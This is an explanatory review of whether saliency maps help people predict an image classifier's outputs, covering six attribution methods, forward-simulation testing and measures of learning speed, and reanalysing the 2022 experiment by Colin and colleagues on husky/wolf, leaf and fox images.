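# Do saliency maps help people learn an image classifier's decision rule, and how quickly?

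## Saliency maps, decision rules and ways to measure how fast people learn

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, shows how much each part of an image mattered to the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. The map is usually a heatmap laid over the image, and a procedure that computes one is called an attribution method. People who build or check classifiers use these maps to see what a classifier responds to. Finding out whether the maps help, and how quickly, takes experiments with people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) reports the experiment that bears most directly on both questions.

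The standard example of the problem is a classifier that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained badly in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten photographs and the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky".

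When the researchers asked how the classifier told the animals apart, 12 of the 27 students mentioned the snow or the background. The students then saw the same ten photographs again with explanations that highlighted the regions behind each output, and 25 of them mentioned it. Some of this large increase may come from the second look, since no comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations. The result also doesn't show how quickly the students learned, because a student who spotted the snow after two photographs counts the same as one who needed all ten.

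### What a classifier outputs and what rule it follows

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image as its input $x$ and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every category $c$. Its output is the category with the highest score. Many classifiers also turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides $e^{S_c}$ by the sum of these exponentials over all categories. If "wolf" scores 2 and "husky" scores 1, softmax gives 73% and 27%. Attribution methods usually start from the raw score because the probability of "wolf" can rise when only the husky score has dropped, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out.

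A classifier's decision rule is the regularity that links images to its outputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows with a toy example how much this rule can differ from the definition of the category. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. A person would go by shape, but the network went by position, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around.

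The training pictures gave the network no reason to use shape rather than position, so it had not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. Training on photographs leaves the same kind of ambiguity. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that recognise cows well there but fail when a cow is on a beach.

A student who knew nothing about the snow but correctly named the animal in each of the ten wolf and husky photographs would have matched the classifier eight times out of ten. Matching it that often therefore doesn't show that a student has learned its rule.

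### Six ways to compute a map

Colin and colleagues compared six attribution methods. Below, $f(x)$ is the score of the category that the map is meant to explain, and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, where 0 is black. Most of the methods use the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes as pixel $i$ changes.

Saliency, which goes back to Simonyan and colleagues, is the size of that gradient and nothing else:

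$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, the method takes the largest of the three values for red, green and blue. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. (Every method here produces a saliency map, but "Saliency" with a capital letter means this method.) The map has a separate value for each pixel and usually looks like scattered bright dots, denser around the object. Because the formula drops the sign, a pixel that counts against "wolf" lights up just like one that counts for it.

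Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$M_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) interpret this product as a rough estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Colin and colleagues print the formula with the gradient's magnitude. The usual version is the signed one above, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The maps are fine-grained and look crisper than plain Saliency maps. Some of that crispness may come from the photograph, because multiplying by it copies its edges into the map. Black pixels always get zero, so a black ball on a white background is never highlighted, however much the classifier depends on it.

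A different weakness of the gradient led Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, to propose Integrated Gradients. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero, because the score has levelled off. Their example has a single input: the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Saliency gives the only input there is no credit at all. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, normally all black, fades it up to the real photograph, and averages the gradient along the way:

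$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the score rose. For any photograph, the values across the map add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, 80 in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. The map is again fine-grained and speckled, and with a black baseline it also gives black pixels a value of zero.

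SmoothGrad is an attempt to get rid of the speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the gradient at a pixel can swing widely between two versions of a photograph that look identical to a person. So they add random noise to the photograph, compute the gradient, repeat this $n$ times and take the average:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

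Here each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh sample of noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well for their photographs, and that using more than 50 samples changed little. The map still has one value per pixel, but the bright points gather into recognisable shapes. They acknowledged that they judged the improvement by eye, and that the speckle might show scattered pixels that truly drive the output, in which case a tidier map is less accurate.

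Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the type of classifier that Grad-CAM requires, passes an image through layers of small pattern detectors, and each detector $k$ produces a grid $A^k$ that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the grids from the last such layer. They first work out how much each detector matters to the category, by averaging the gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of its grid:

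$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Then they add up the grids with those weights and set anything negative to zero:

$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. When the grid is stretched over a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map is coarse, with only one or a few soft blobs. They acknowledge this limitation. Their map for "tiger cat" locates the cat easily but is too blurred to show that its stripes and pointed ears make it a tiger cat.

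Occlusion is the oldest of the six together with Saliency, and the easiest to explain. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded what happened to the output at each position. The value for a patch is the drop in score when something covers it:

$$M_i = f(x) - f(x_{\text{patch } i \text{ covered}})$$

In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the classifier's answer switched to "tennis ball". Colin and colleagues used a patch one tenth as wide as the image, which gives a grid of about a hundred positions. Occlusion maps are therefore coarse and blocky. They often resemble Grad-CAM maps, though Grad-CAM takes far less computation.

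A made-up image of four pixels is enough to do an Occlusion map by hand. Say the top row has the values 0.5 and 0.5, the bottom row has 1 and 0.5, and the "wolf" score is

$$f = 1 \times \text{top left} + 4 \times \text{bottom left} + 4 \times \text{bottom right}.$$

The score is 0.5 + 4 + 2 = 6.5. Blacking out the top left pixel lowers it to 6, so that pixel gets 0.5. The top right pixel gets 0, the bottom left 4 and the bottom right 2. A person looking at this map sees a bright bottom row, which is where the snow would be. Saliency would give 1 and 0 for the top row and 4 and 4 for the bottom, because it measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, regardless of the pixel's brightness.

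If the function instead counts only the brighter of the two bottom pixels, and both are fully white, covering either one alone changes nothing because the other is still there. Occlusion with a one-pixel patch therefore leaves the whole bottom row of the map dark, while a patch that covers both pixels lowers the output by 4. Ancona and colleagues show the same effect in real photographs, where the main subject stands out only once the patches are large. Whoever computes the map chooses the patch size, and a different size can produce a different map of the same classifier.

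Four of the six methods (Saliency, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) give fine-grained maps, while Grad-CAM and Occlusion give coarse ones. This difference is likely to matter to a learner, because a field of snow that fills a third of a picture is still recognizable in a blurry map, but the vein of a leaf is not.

All six also answer a narrower question than people tend to have. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "why husky?" from "why husky and not Shih-tzu?", and classes Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients as answering the first. Suppose grey fur adds 3 to the wolf score and 3 to the husky score. A map for "wolf" will highlight the fur, even though it doesn't affect which of the two the classifier picks.

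### Forward simulation

To test whether somebody has learned a decision rule, researchers mostly use forward simulation, in which the person sees an image and predicts the classifier's output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes this test and specifies that the prediction should match the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", the right response is "wolf". The paper distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation, in which the person says what change to the input would produce a different output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) still describes a useful explanation as one that lets somebody reproduce the classifier's behaviour on inputs held back for the test.

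Correctly predicting a classifier's output on new images is arguably evidence of understanding, because someone who has found the rule can apply it to images they haven't seen. Colin and colleagues argue from very simple classifiers, which people call interpretable because they can work out the output in their heads. The test also doesn't depend on what people think of an explanation, which is an advantage because a participant may find a map convincing and still have no idea what the classifier will do with the next picture.

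In the original proposal, people see the explanation while predicting the classifier's output. Hase and Bansal object in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that many explanations then give the answer away, as one that prints the classifier's probability for "wolf" would. Colin and colleagues therefore show maps only during learning, not during the test, so people have to predict from what they remember or have worked out. Where prior knowledge is likely to interfere, they also choose images so that the classifier is wrong on half of them. Someone who just names the animal then scores 50%, rather than the 80% they would have scored on the ten photographs used in 2016. A baseline group sees images and outputs but no maps, which shows how much people learn without them.

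Even so, a forward simulation score combines faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what drives the output, with intelligibility. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) counts it as a strength that the test covers both, but a low score does not show which of the two was missing. A high score is also limited, because different rules can agree on every test image. Someone who thinks the wolf classifier's rule is "snow" will predict its answers almost perfectly, then go wrong on a husky lying on a white carpet, because the classifier only needs a pale area at the bottom of the picture to answer "wolf".

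### Four measurements that all go by the name of speed

Total time is the number of seconds a participant spends on the whole experiment, including looking at the pictures, thinking, answering, scrolling back and pausing. Colin and colleagues report the average total time for each attribution method as "reaction time", which can be confusing because psychologists use that term for the time taken to give a single response.

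That single-response figure is the response time, which is how long a person takes to answer one item after it appears. In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Schmidt and Biessmann use it to measure explanation quality, on the premise that faster and more accurate decisions indicate intuitive understanding. They divide the information that people's answers carry about the classifier's outputs, in bits, by the average response time. With two equally common categories, perfect agreement with the classifier gives one bit per answer and random guessing gives zero, so a person who always agrees and takes four seconds per answer scores 0.25 bits per second.

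The number of examples needed is how many training images a person must see before reaching some level of prediction accuracy, say 80%. Of the four measurements, this is the closest to what people usually mean by a quick learner. It ignores time, so a person who spends a full minute on each of five images could be a fast learner by this measure and a slow one by total time. Colin and colleagues test people after 5, 10 and 15 training images, so their data allow a rough estimate.

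How briefly people can see a display and still read it is a question about vision. *SketchXplain* (2026) describes a test in which participants saw visual explanations of a facial-expression classifier for between 33.3 and 500 milliseconds, with a flash of random lines before and after, to test whether they could still infer the classifier's label. Much longer exposures can be too short if people are attending to something else. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) asked people to judge one set of marks in a scatterplot while another set formed a dinosaur. With one second to look, 93% missed the dinosaur, and with two and a half seconds, 61% did. When people had no reason to ignore the marks that formed the dinosaur, 25% and 11% missed it. A heatmap is a simpler display than a scatterplot, but the same problem seems to apply, since a person busy identifying the animal in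 a picture may not notice that the heatmap highlights the snow. To learn the rule, they would have to notice that it highlights snow in picture after picture.

Doshi-Velez and Kim give a reason why it matters which of these an experiment measures. Someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has seconds to understand an explanation, whereas a scientist studying a large data set may be willing to spend hours on it.

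### The speed–accuracy trade-off

People can answer faster if they accept more mistakes, which is a problem for both total time and response time as measures. Psychologists have studied this tradeoff for over a century. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, writes that few behavioural effects are as widespread, and reports it in insects and rodents as well as primates. The usual account is that a person gathers evidence until it passes some threshold and then responds. *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test* notes that it remains hard to predict whether a given participant will set a low threshold, and be quick and error-prone, or a high one.

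An invented example shows how a participant's caution can distort comparisons of response time and accuracy. Suppose that each second of looking at a picture gives a participant one hint about the classifier's output, and that 70% of hints are right. A hasty participant answers on the first hint, after one second, and is correct 70% of the time. A careful participant who understands the rule equally well waits for five hints, goes with the majority, and is correct 84% of the time after five seconds. The hasty participant looks five times as quick to understand if we compare response times, while the careful one looks better informed if we compare accuracy. If the careful participant understood the rule better, so that 80% of their hints were right, their accuracy would rise to 94%, but they would still take five seconds and so be slower than the hasty participant, who understands less.

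Combining the measures into a single score does not remove the difficulty. With two equally common categories, the hasty participant scores about 0.12 bits per second and the careful one about 0.07, although both have the same explanation and the same understanding.

This is why *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* warns against reading either speed or accuracy directly as ability. Researchers can instead fit a model of the decision process to both measures together, or fix how long the picture stays on the screen, as exposure experiments do, which takes part of the choice away from the participant. The number of examples needed is less affected by this problem, but somebody who clicks through the training pictures will still need more of them.

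Pay can lower the threshold. Colin and colleagues recruited participants online and paid each a flat $1.40 for a session of roughly five to eight minutes. That is about $17 an hour for someone who finishes in five minutes and about $10.50 for someone who takes eight.

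## The 2022 learning experiment: accuracy with six methods on three image sets

Colin and colleagues tested saliency maps for three uses: finding out that a classifier is biased, learning a strategy that people don't already know, and understanding why a normally accurate classifier makes mistakes. Each test had its own images, in two categories. Maps improved people's predictions in the first two tests but not in the third. Of the six methods, Grad-CAM scored highest in the first test and lowest in the third.

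### The three image sets

Husky vs. Wolf recreates the 2016 snow problem, so a participant who works out that the classifier relies on the background has found its bias.

Leaves contains images of two kinds of leaf that people without botanical training can hardly tell apart. Participants start with little idea which is which, so they must learn during the experiment to make any useful predictions. The maps are meant to show them which features of the leaves the classifier uses.

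The remaining set contains kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The classifier is good, but Colin and colleagues chose the pictures so that it misclassified half of them.

Here and in Husky vs. Wolf, the even balance of correct and incorrect outputs keeps people from beating chance just by naming the animal, unless they make the same mistakes as the classifier. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes a test with the same balance, in which language models replaced the participants and the classifiers sorted texts. A language model given only the task and the category names still matched more than 70% of the outputs on several data sets. Labelling every text correctly would have matched 50%, so the model must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. People could likewise make the same mistake as the classifier when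 a husky looks like a wolf. Comparison with the baseline group guards against this, since its members would make those mistakes too.

### What a participant did

Each participant completed three sessions. In each one, they studied five training images one at a time, along with the classifier's output and, except in the baseline group, a map. They then predicted the output for seven new images shown without maps. Over the three sessions, each person saw 15 training images and made 21 predictions. While predicting, they could consult a panel of earlier training examples, which Colin and colleagues call a reservoir, so that the score would depend less on memory.

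Participants saw the classifier's answers but never the correct labels. Colin and colleagues left the labels out because they are unnecessary for the task and could bias people, presumably towards giving the correct answer instead of the classifier's.

Each person took part in only one of eight conditions: the baseline, a control condition and the six attribution methods. Unlike the graduate students in 2016, participants therefore did not see the same pictures both without and with explanations.

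The control group received bottom-up saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that stand out visually and are computed from the picture alone, without the classifier. Any heatmap might help people by making them look harder at the training images. If that were the only benefit, the control group would improve as much as the others.

Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test so that participants couldn't read the answer from them. If the maps highlighted the ground for "wolf" and the animal's face for "husky", someone who had noticed this could predict every output with the map on the screen but be unable to do so from the photograph alone. They also argue, drawing on psychology, that explanations help people learn general rules that carry over to new cases, so new cases are the right test. Because the maps were hidden, the experiment provides little evidence about people who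 can look at the map while they decide, as they often can in practice.

### From 1,150 recruits to 723 participants

The paper's abstract gives a total of 1,150 participants, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Colin and colleagues removed 427 of them (37%) for not cooperating, which left 723 for the statistical tests. They wanted 30 people in each of the eight conditions after these removals, or 240 per image set, and got 242, 240 and 241.

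The screening had three stages, which *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail because its later experiment followed the same procedure. Participants first practised on simple images and had to predict the outputs correctly. Then they took a short quiz about the goal of the study. Finally, the last picture in each test was one they had already seen and could find in the panel, and anyone who got it wrong was excluded.

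Such strict screening is reasonable for online work, where some people click through as fast as they can. But it means the results describe only people who understood the instructions and stayed attentive. It also leaves about 60 people in a comparison between one method and the baseline, far fewer than 1,150.

### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues summarise each method with a Utility score, which compares the accuracy of people who trained with explanations to that of the baseline group. After $K$ training images it is

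$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the category the classifier outputs for image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who saw the same training images but no explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means people did worse with them.

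For Grad-CAM on Husky vs. Wolf, accuracy in the three sessions was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%. The baseline group reached 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are therefore

$$\frac{77.6}{55.7} \approx 1.39, \qquad \frac{85.7}{66.2} \approx 1.29, \qquad \frac{84.1}{62.9} \approx 1.34.$$

Colin and colleagues define the overall score as the area under the curve through these three points. Their reported score, 1.34, equals the plain average of the ratios.

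Because Utility is a ratio, its maximum is lower when people do better without help. The baseline group averaged 62% on Husky vs. Wolf, so perfect predictions in every session would have earned a Utility of about 1.63. On Leaves, the baseline group averaged 75% and the maximum was about 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM's score on Husky vs. Wolf. Comparing Utility scores between image sets therefore makes the maps look less helpful on Leaves than they were. Grad-CAM closed 54% of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy on Husky vs. Wolf, and SmoothGrad closed 40% on Leaves. Their Utility scores, 1.34 and 1.13, make the difference look much larger.

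### Results on each image set

The table gives the average of the three session accuracies, in per cent, with the Utility score in brackets. An asterisk marks a method that did significantly better than the baseline.

| Condition | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control | 58.6 (0.95) | 76.7 (1.02) | 56.1 (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6 (1.06) | 84.8 (1.13)* | 60.0 (1.00) |
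| Gradient × Input | 65.7 (1.06) | 79.6 (1.05) | 56.7 (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 (1.15) | 83.4 (1.11)* | 58.7 (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 (1.20)* | 85.0 (1.13)* | 55.6 (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 74.9 (1.22)* | 82.6 (1.10) | 55.4 (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 (1.34)* | 82.6 (1.10) | 53.7 (0.90) |

Colin and colleagues tested for significant differences using an analysis of variance, which checks whether the eight groups differ more than expected by chance. They then used Tukey's test, which compares the groups in pairs and corrects for the large number of comparisons.

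Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were the three methods that beat the baseline on Husky vs. Wolf. Grad-CAM beat it by 21 percentage points, the largest effect in the experiment. The control group also saw heatmaps but scored 24 points below the Grad-CAM group, which is good evidence that people learned something from the content of the maps. This is the best result to cite for the claim that saliency maps can teach people a decision rule, but the rule was unusually easy. It fits into one sentence, and the relevant part of the picture is large and has a familiar name.

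The baseline group scored 62% on this set. These participants saw 15 photographs with the classifier's outputs, which often named the wrong animal, and most of them apparently did not conclude that the classifier was relying on the snow. Without a map, an error on a husky gives a person little reason to suspect the ground rather than the ears or the fur.

Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than the baseline on Leaves. Their gains were smaller, at 8 to 10 points, and the methods were closer together. Even the weakest, Gradient × Input, was 4 points above the baseline. The baseline group also learned a fair amount from the leaves alone, rising from 70% accuracy in the first session to 79% in the third.

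No method helped with the foxes. Average accuracy with Saliency was level with the baseline, and with the other five methods it was lower, by 6 points for Grad-CAM. The groups were too small to rule out a small benefit, but a large one should have raised at least some of the six averages clearly above the baseline.

This failure has at least two possible explanations. The maps may have been uninformative. If the classifier uses the fox whether it outputs "kit fox" or "red fox", the map highlights the fox in both cases, and the participant learns nothing about what decided the label. Or the classifier's mistakes on these pictures may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, in which case no explanation would have helped much. The accuracy figures are consistent with both. Colin and colleagues looked for the cause in properties of the maps, such as their visual complexity,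 rather than in the classifier.

The researchers name SmoothGrad as the most useful of the six methods. It is the only one that beat the baseline significantly on two image sets. Averaged over all three sets, Grad-CAM has a higher Utility (1.11 against 1.09) because of its result on the wolves, but a difference of 0.02 is too small to choose a method by.

Fel (2024) summarizes the results differently in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, saying that the maps are sufficient for finding biases in simple contexts but ineffective in complex scenarios. That fits the wolf and fox results, but not the Leaves results very well. Colin and colleagues chose Leaves because the task is so hard for non-experts, yet three of the six methods helped there.

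### Coarse maps for snow, fine maps for leaves

Grad-CAM and Occlusion, which produce coarse maps, both did well on Husky vs. Wolf. On Leaves, neither was significantly better than the baseline, while three methods with fine-grained maps were. Colin and colleagues suggest that a coarse map can point out a large feature that the classifier uses, such as snow, but not a small one, such as a detail of a leaf.

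They proposed this hypothesis after seeing the results, and the numbers support only part of it. On Husky vs. Wolf, the two coarse methods averaged 79% and the four fine-grained ones 69%. On Leaves, the averages were 82.6% and 83.2%, so the advantage of coarse maps disappeared but did not clearly reverse. Integrated Gradients was significantly better than the baseline there and Grad-CAM was not, yet the two were less than one point apart. A difference that small can put two methods on opposite sides of a significance threshold without being evidence that either is better.

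SmoothGrad also fits the hypothesis poorly, since its maps have a value for every pixel and it did nearly as well as Occlusion on the wolf images. Averaging may well make its maps easier to read than those of the other fine-grained methods by gathering the bright points into shapes, but that would mean resolution isn't the only thing that matters.

The six methods differ in resolution, in how they calculate their maps, and often in which regions they highlight, so comparing Grad-CAM with Saliency can't isolate the effect of resolution. A direct test would blur one method's maps to various degrees and show each version to a new group of people. If the hypothesis is right, blurring should reduce accuracy only slightly for the wolves and much more for the leaves.

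### Whether uninformative maps do harm

Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak. The result would be important if true, because it would mean that a useless map does harm rather than just wasting time.

On Husky vs. Wolf, the control group scored below the baseline in every session, by an average of 3 points. On the fox images, it averaged 4 points below the baseline, mostly because of the last session, when it scored 48.5% and the baseline scored 58.8%. In the first session, it was 2 points above. On Leaves, the control group was 1 to 2 points above the baseline in all three sessions.

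These differences are small compared with the variation between people. In the later experiment by Geng and colleagues, the baseline group's individual scores on Husky vs. Wolf had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If scores varied that much in 2022, the difference between two groups of 30 would have a standard error of about 5 points, so gaps of 3 or 4 points could easily come from chance.

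Geng and colleagues also had a control group on each of their three image sets, with Utility scores of 0.92, 1.00 and 0.93. None was significantly below the baseline. Including the 2022 control scores, four are below 1, one is at 1 and one is above 1, which looks like a weak pattern. But it isn't clear that the two control conditions were the same. Geng and colleagues call their control maps bottom-up saliency maps, but cite the paper by Simonyan and colleagues that introduced gradient-based Saliency. If they used those maps, their control group received real explanations, and the 0.92 on Husky vs. Wolf would be a second score for Saliency, which scored 1.06 there in 2022.

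A misleading map could still plausibly do harm, at least with the wolves. The animal usually stands out most in an animal photograph, and a map that highlights it would draw attention away from the snow, the one thing a participant needs to notice. A picture of a single leaf contains fewer distractions.

### How far the results carry

The experiment used few categories and few rules. Colin and colleagues chose two categories per image set because more would have made the task harder to follow, and they note that any problem can be recast as one category against all the rest. That is mathematically true, but a person learning to tell "wolf" from "husky" has only two possible answers to consider, while someone checking a classifier with a thousand categories has to work out which of the others it might have chosen.

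Each image set came with only one classifier, so the experiment can't separate their effects. When Grad-CAM does well on the wolves and badly on the foxes, the reason could be the pictures, the rule, the balance of errors or something about the particular network. Three image sets are also too few to establish which kinds of task suit saliency maps in general.

Each session tested people on only seven pictures, so one answer moves a person's score by 14 points, and 30 people give about 210 answers per session. A few very easy or misleading pictures could shift the result for everyone who saw them. The difference between groups has a standard error of about 5 points, so a method could raise accuracy by 5 points, which might be useful in practice, and still show no significant effect.

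The participants were online workers without special training. This was deliberate for Leaves, but people who debug classifiers usually know something about how classifiers fail. An engineer who has heard of the snow problem would check the background early, with or without a map, and might gain less from Grad-CAM than these participants did. With the foxes, experts might gain more than the participants did if they can interpret maps that beginners can't.

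One advantage of the procedure is its low cost, which Colin and colleagues put at about $50 for each method on each image set. In principle, researchers can test a new method on new participants without repeating the whole experiment.

### Later uses of the procedure

Several researchers have since used the procedure, mostly to test other kinds of explanation. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), whose team overlaps with the original one, tested explanations based on visual concepts and reported an improvement in two of the three situations. Geng and colleagues also tested concept explanations, with new participants and new baseline groups, so their experiment is the more useful check on the original. They did not rerun the comparison of the six attribution methods.

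Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people on Prolific, another platform for online studies, and 465 passed the screening. They lost 12% of participants, compared with 37% in 2022, perhaps because they admitted only people with an excellent record on earlier tasks. They kept the husky and wolf images and the fox images, but replaced Leaves with otters and beavers because the leaf pictures were no longer available. The missing pictures also make the Leaves results harder to check.

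| Baseline group, average accuracy (%) | Colin and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Husky vs. Wolf | 61.6 | 68.2 |
| Leaves, later Otter vs. Beaver | 75.2 | 89.0 |
| Foxes | 59.9 | 85.7 |

The huskies and wolves gave similar results in 2022 and 2025, but the foxes did not. If the classifier had been wrong on half the fox pictures in 2025, a person who named every fox correctly would also have needed to predict about 71% of its errors to reach 85.7%. It seems more likely that the fox pictures no longer had the same balance of correct and incorrect classifications. Geng and colleagues point out that no explanation beat the baseline on the foxes in their experiment either. This is weak support for the 2022 result, since people who are already right 86% of the time have much less room to improve than people at 60%.

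The otter and beaver images are also a poor substitute for the leaf images, which were valuable because prior knowledge didn't help people classify them. With otters and beavers, the baseline group was right 84% of the time after only five training images, probably because most people can already tell the two animals apart.

Geng and colleagues object that earlier work with this procedure does not report whether the data met the assumptions of the analysis of variance. One of these is that scores within each group roughly follow a bell curve. Many of their own scores did not, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a lot of people were close to it, so they switched to tests that don't need the assumption. The objection is fair, but it probably matters little for Grad-CAM on the wolves, where the effect is large and the scores were further from 100%. It matters more for the narrower results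 on Leaves.

In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with the same aim but a different design. They explain a classifier with a scorecard. Coloured parts of a photograph earn points if they cover enough of it, and the classifier should answer "yes" if the total is high enough. Thirty volunteers studied the scorecards of three classifiers, with six solved examples for each, and then predicted the answers for 24 new photographs. Nobody told them that the classifiers were looking for prairie chickens, beagles and school buses. Their predictions matched the classifier's answers on 60.4% of the photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and using the scorecards perfectly would give 87.5%.

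This 60.4% is hard to compare with the results for heatmaps because there was no baseline group, so nobody knows how well the volunteers would have done with the solved examples alone. The balance of correct answers and mistakes is also different. Half the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no", so a person who always gave the same answer would have scored only 50%. But the classifier mistook another object for its target in only one of every eight photographs. A volunteer who guessed from the examples that the target was a school bus, ignored the points and just looked for school buses would have matched the classifier on the other seven and scored 87.5%.

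## Speed in the 2022 experiment: seconds spent and examples needed

On Husky vs. Wolf, participants with Grad-CAM maps learned the most about the classifier, as measured by Utility score, and were also the fastest, taking an average of 168.9 seconds. On the leaves, participants with Grad-CAM were again the fastest, at 154.6 seconds, but the method wasn't among the three that significantly beat the baseline. Participants with SmoothGrad were the slowest, at 268.8 seconds, and the method tied with Saliency for the highest Utility.

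These figures come from an appendix table in the paper by Colin and colleagues, which lists the average total time for each of the six methods on each image set. They conclude that there is no trend between time and usefulness, and Fel reprints the table and the conclusion unchanged in his thesis. The conclusion describes the table fairly, but a real trend could easily go unnoticed in so small a table, and it remains unclear whether maps make people faster at all.

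Colin and colleagues also suggest in the appendix that people seem to need more time to pick up the fine features of leaves from the coarse Grad-CAM and Occlusion maps, but the Grad-CAM group finished the leaf task first. Perhaps "more time" meant more examples, or perhaps people with coarse maps soon stopped looking for detail.

### What six averages can show

The Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, from −1 (one quantity falls steadily as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together). On Husky vs. Wolf, the negative correlation between average time and Utility score is due almost entirely to Grad-CAM. Across all six methods it is about −0.60, which suggests that faster groups learned more, but without Grad-CAM it is about +0.93, so the slower groups among the other five did better.

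The rank correlation uses only the order of the methods, which limits the influence of a single extreme value. It is close to zero for the six methods on Husky vs. Wolf, and both correlations are close to zero on Leaves.

Someone could therefore use the wolf times to argue that good maps are quick to read or, by leaving out one method, that learning from maps takes patience. Six points are too few to settle this. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.60 from six points runs from about −0.95 to +0.41, which includes very strong negative, zero and moderate positive correlations. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) used simulations to show that estimates typically stabilize at about 250 cases. Each point here averages about 30 people, which makes it more precise, but there are still only six methods.

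On the foxes, groups that took longer predicted worse. The correlation is about −0.88, which is statistically significant even with six points. It is still weak evidence, because the Utility scores on the foxes differ by no more than chance would produce, so the correlation mostly relates time to noise. Testing three image sets also gives about a 14% chance that at least one correlation will look significant when none is real. If the relationship is real, confusion could explain it, since people who can't find a rule may keep looking for one.

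The individual data would be more informative. On each image set, about 180 people saw one of the six kinds of map, and researchers could correlate each person's time with their accuracy. Within a single method, this would show whether people who take longer predict better. Finding out whether better maps are quicker to learn from would instead require comparing many more than six methods, or a few methods that differ in one controlled respect.

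### What the seconds include

The table gives no time for the baseline group, so we can't tell whether 168.9 seconds is fast. People who saw no maps had less to look at, so they may have finished sooner than the Grad-CAM group, or they may have spent longer working out why the classifier called a husky a wolf. We can use the table to rank the six methods, but not to tell whether any of them was faster than seeing no maps.

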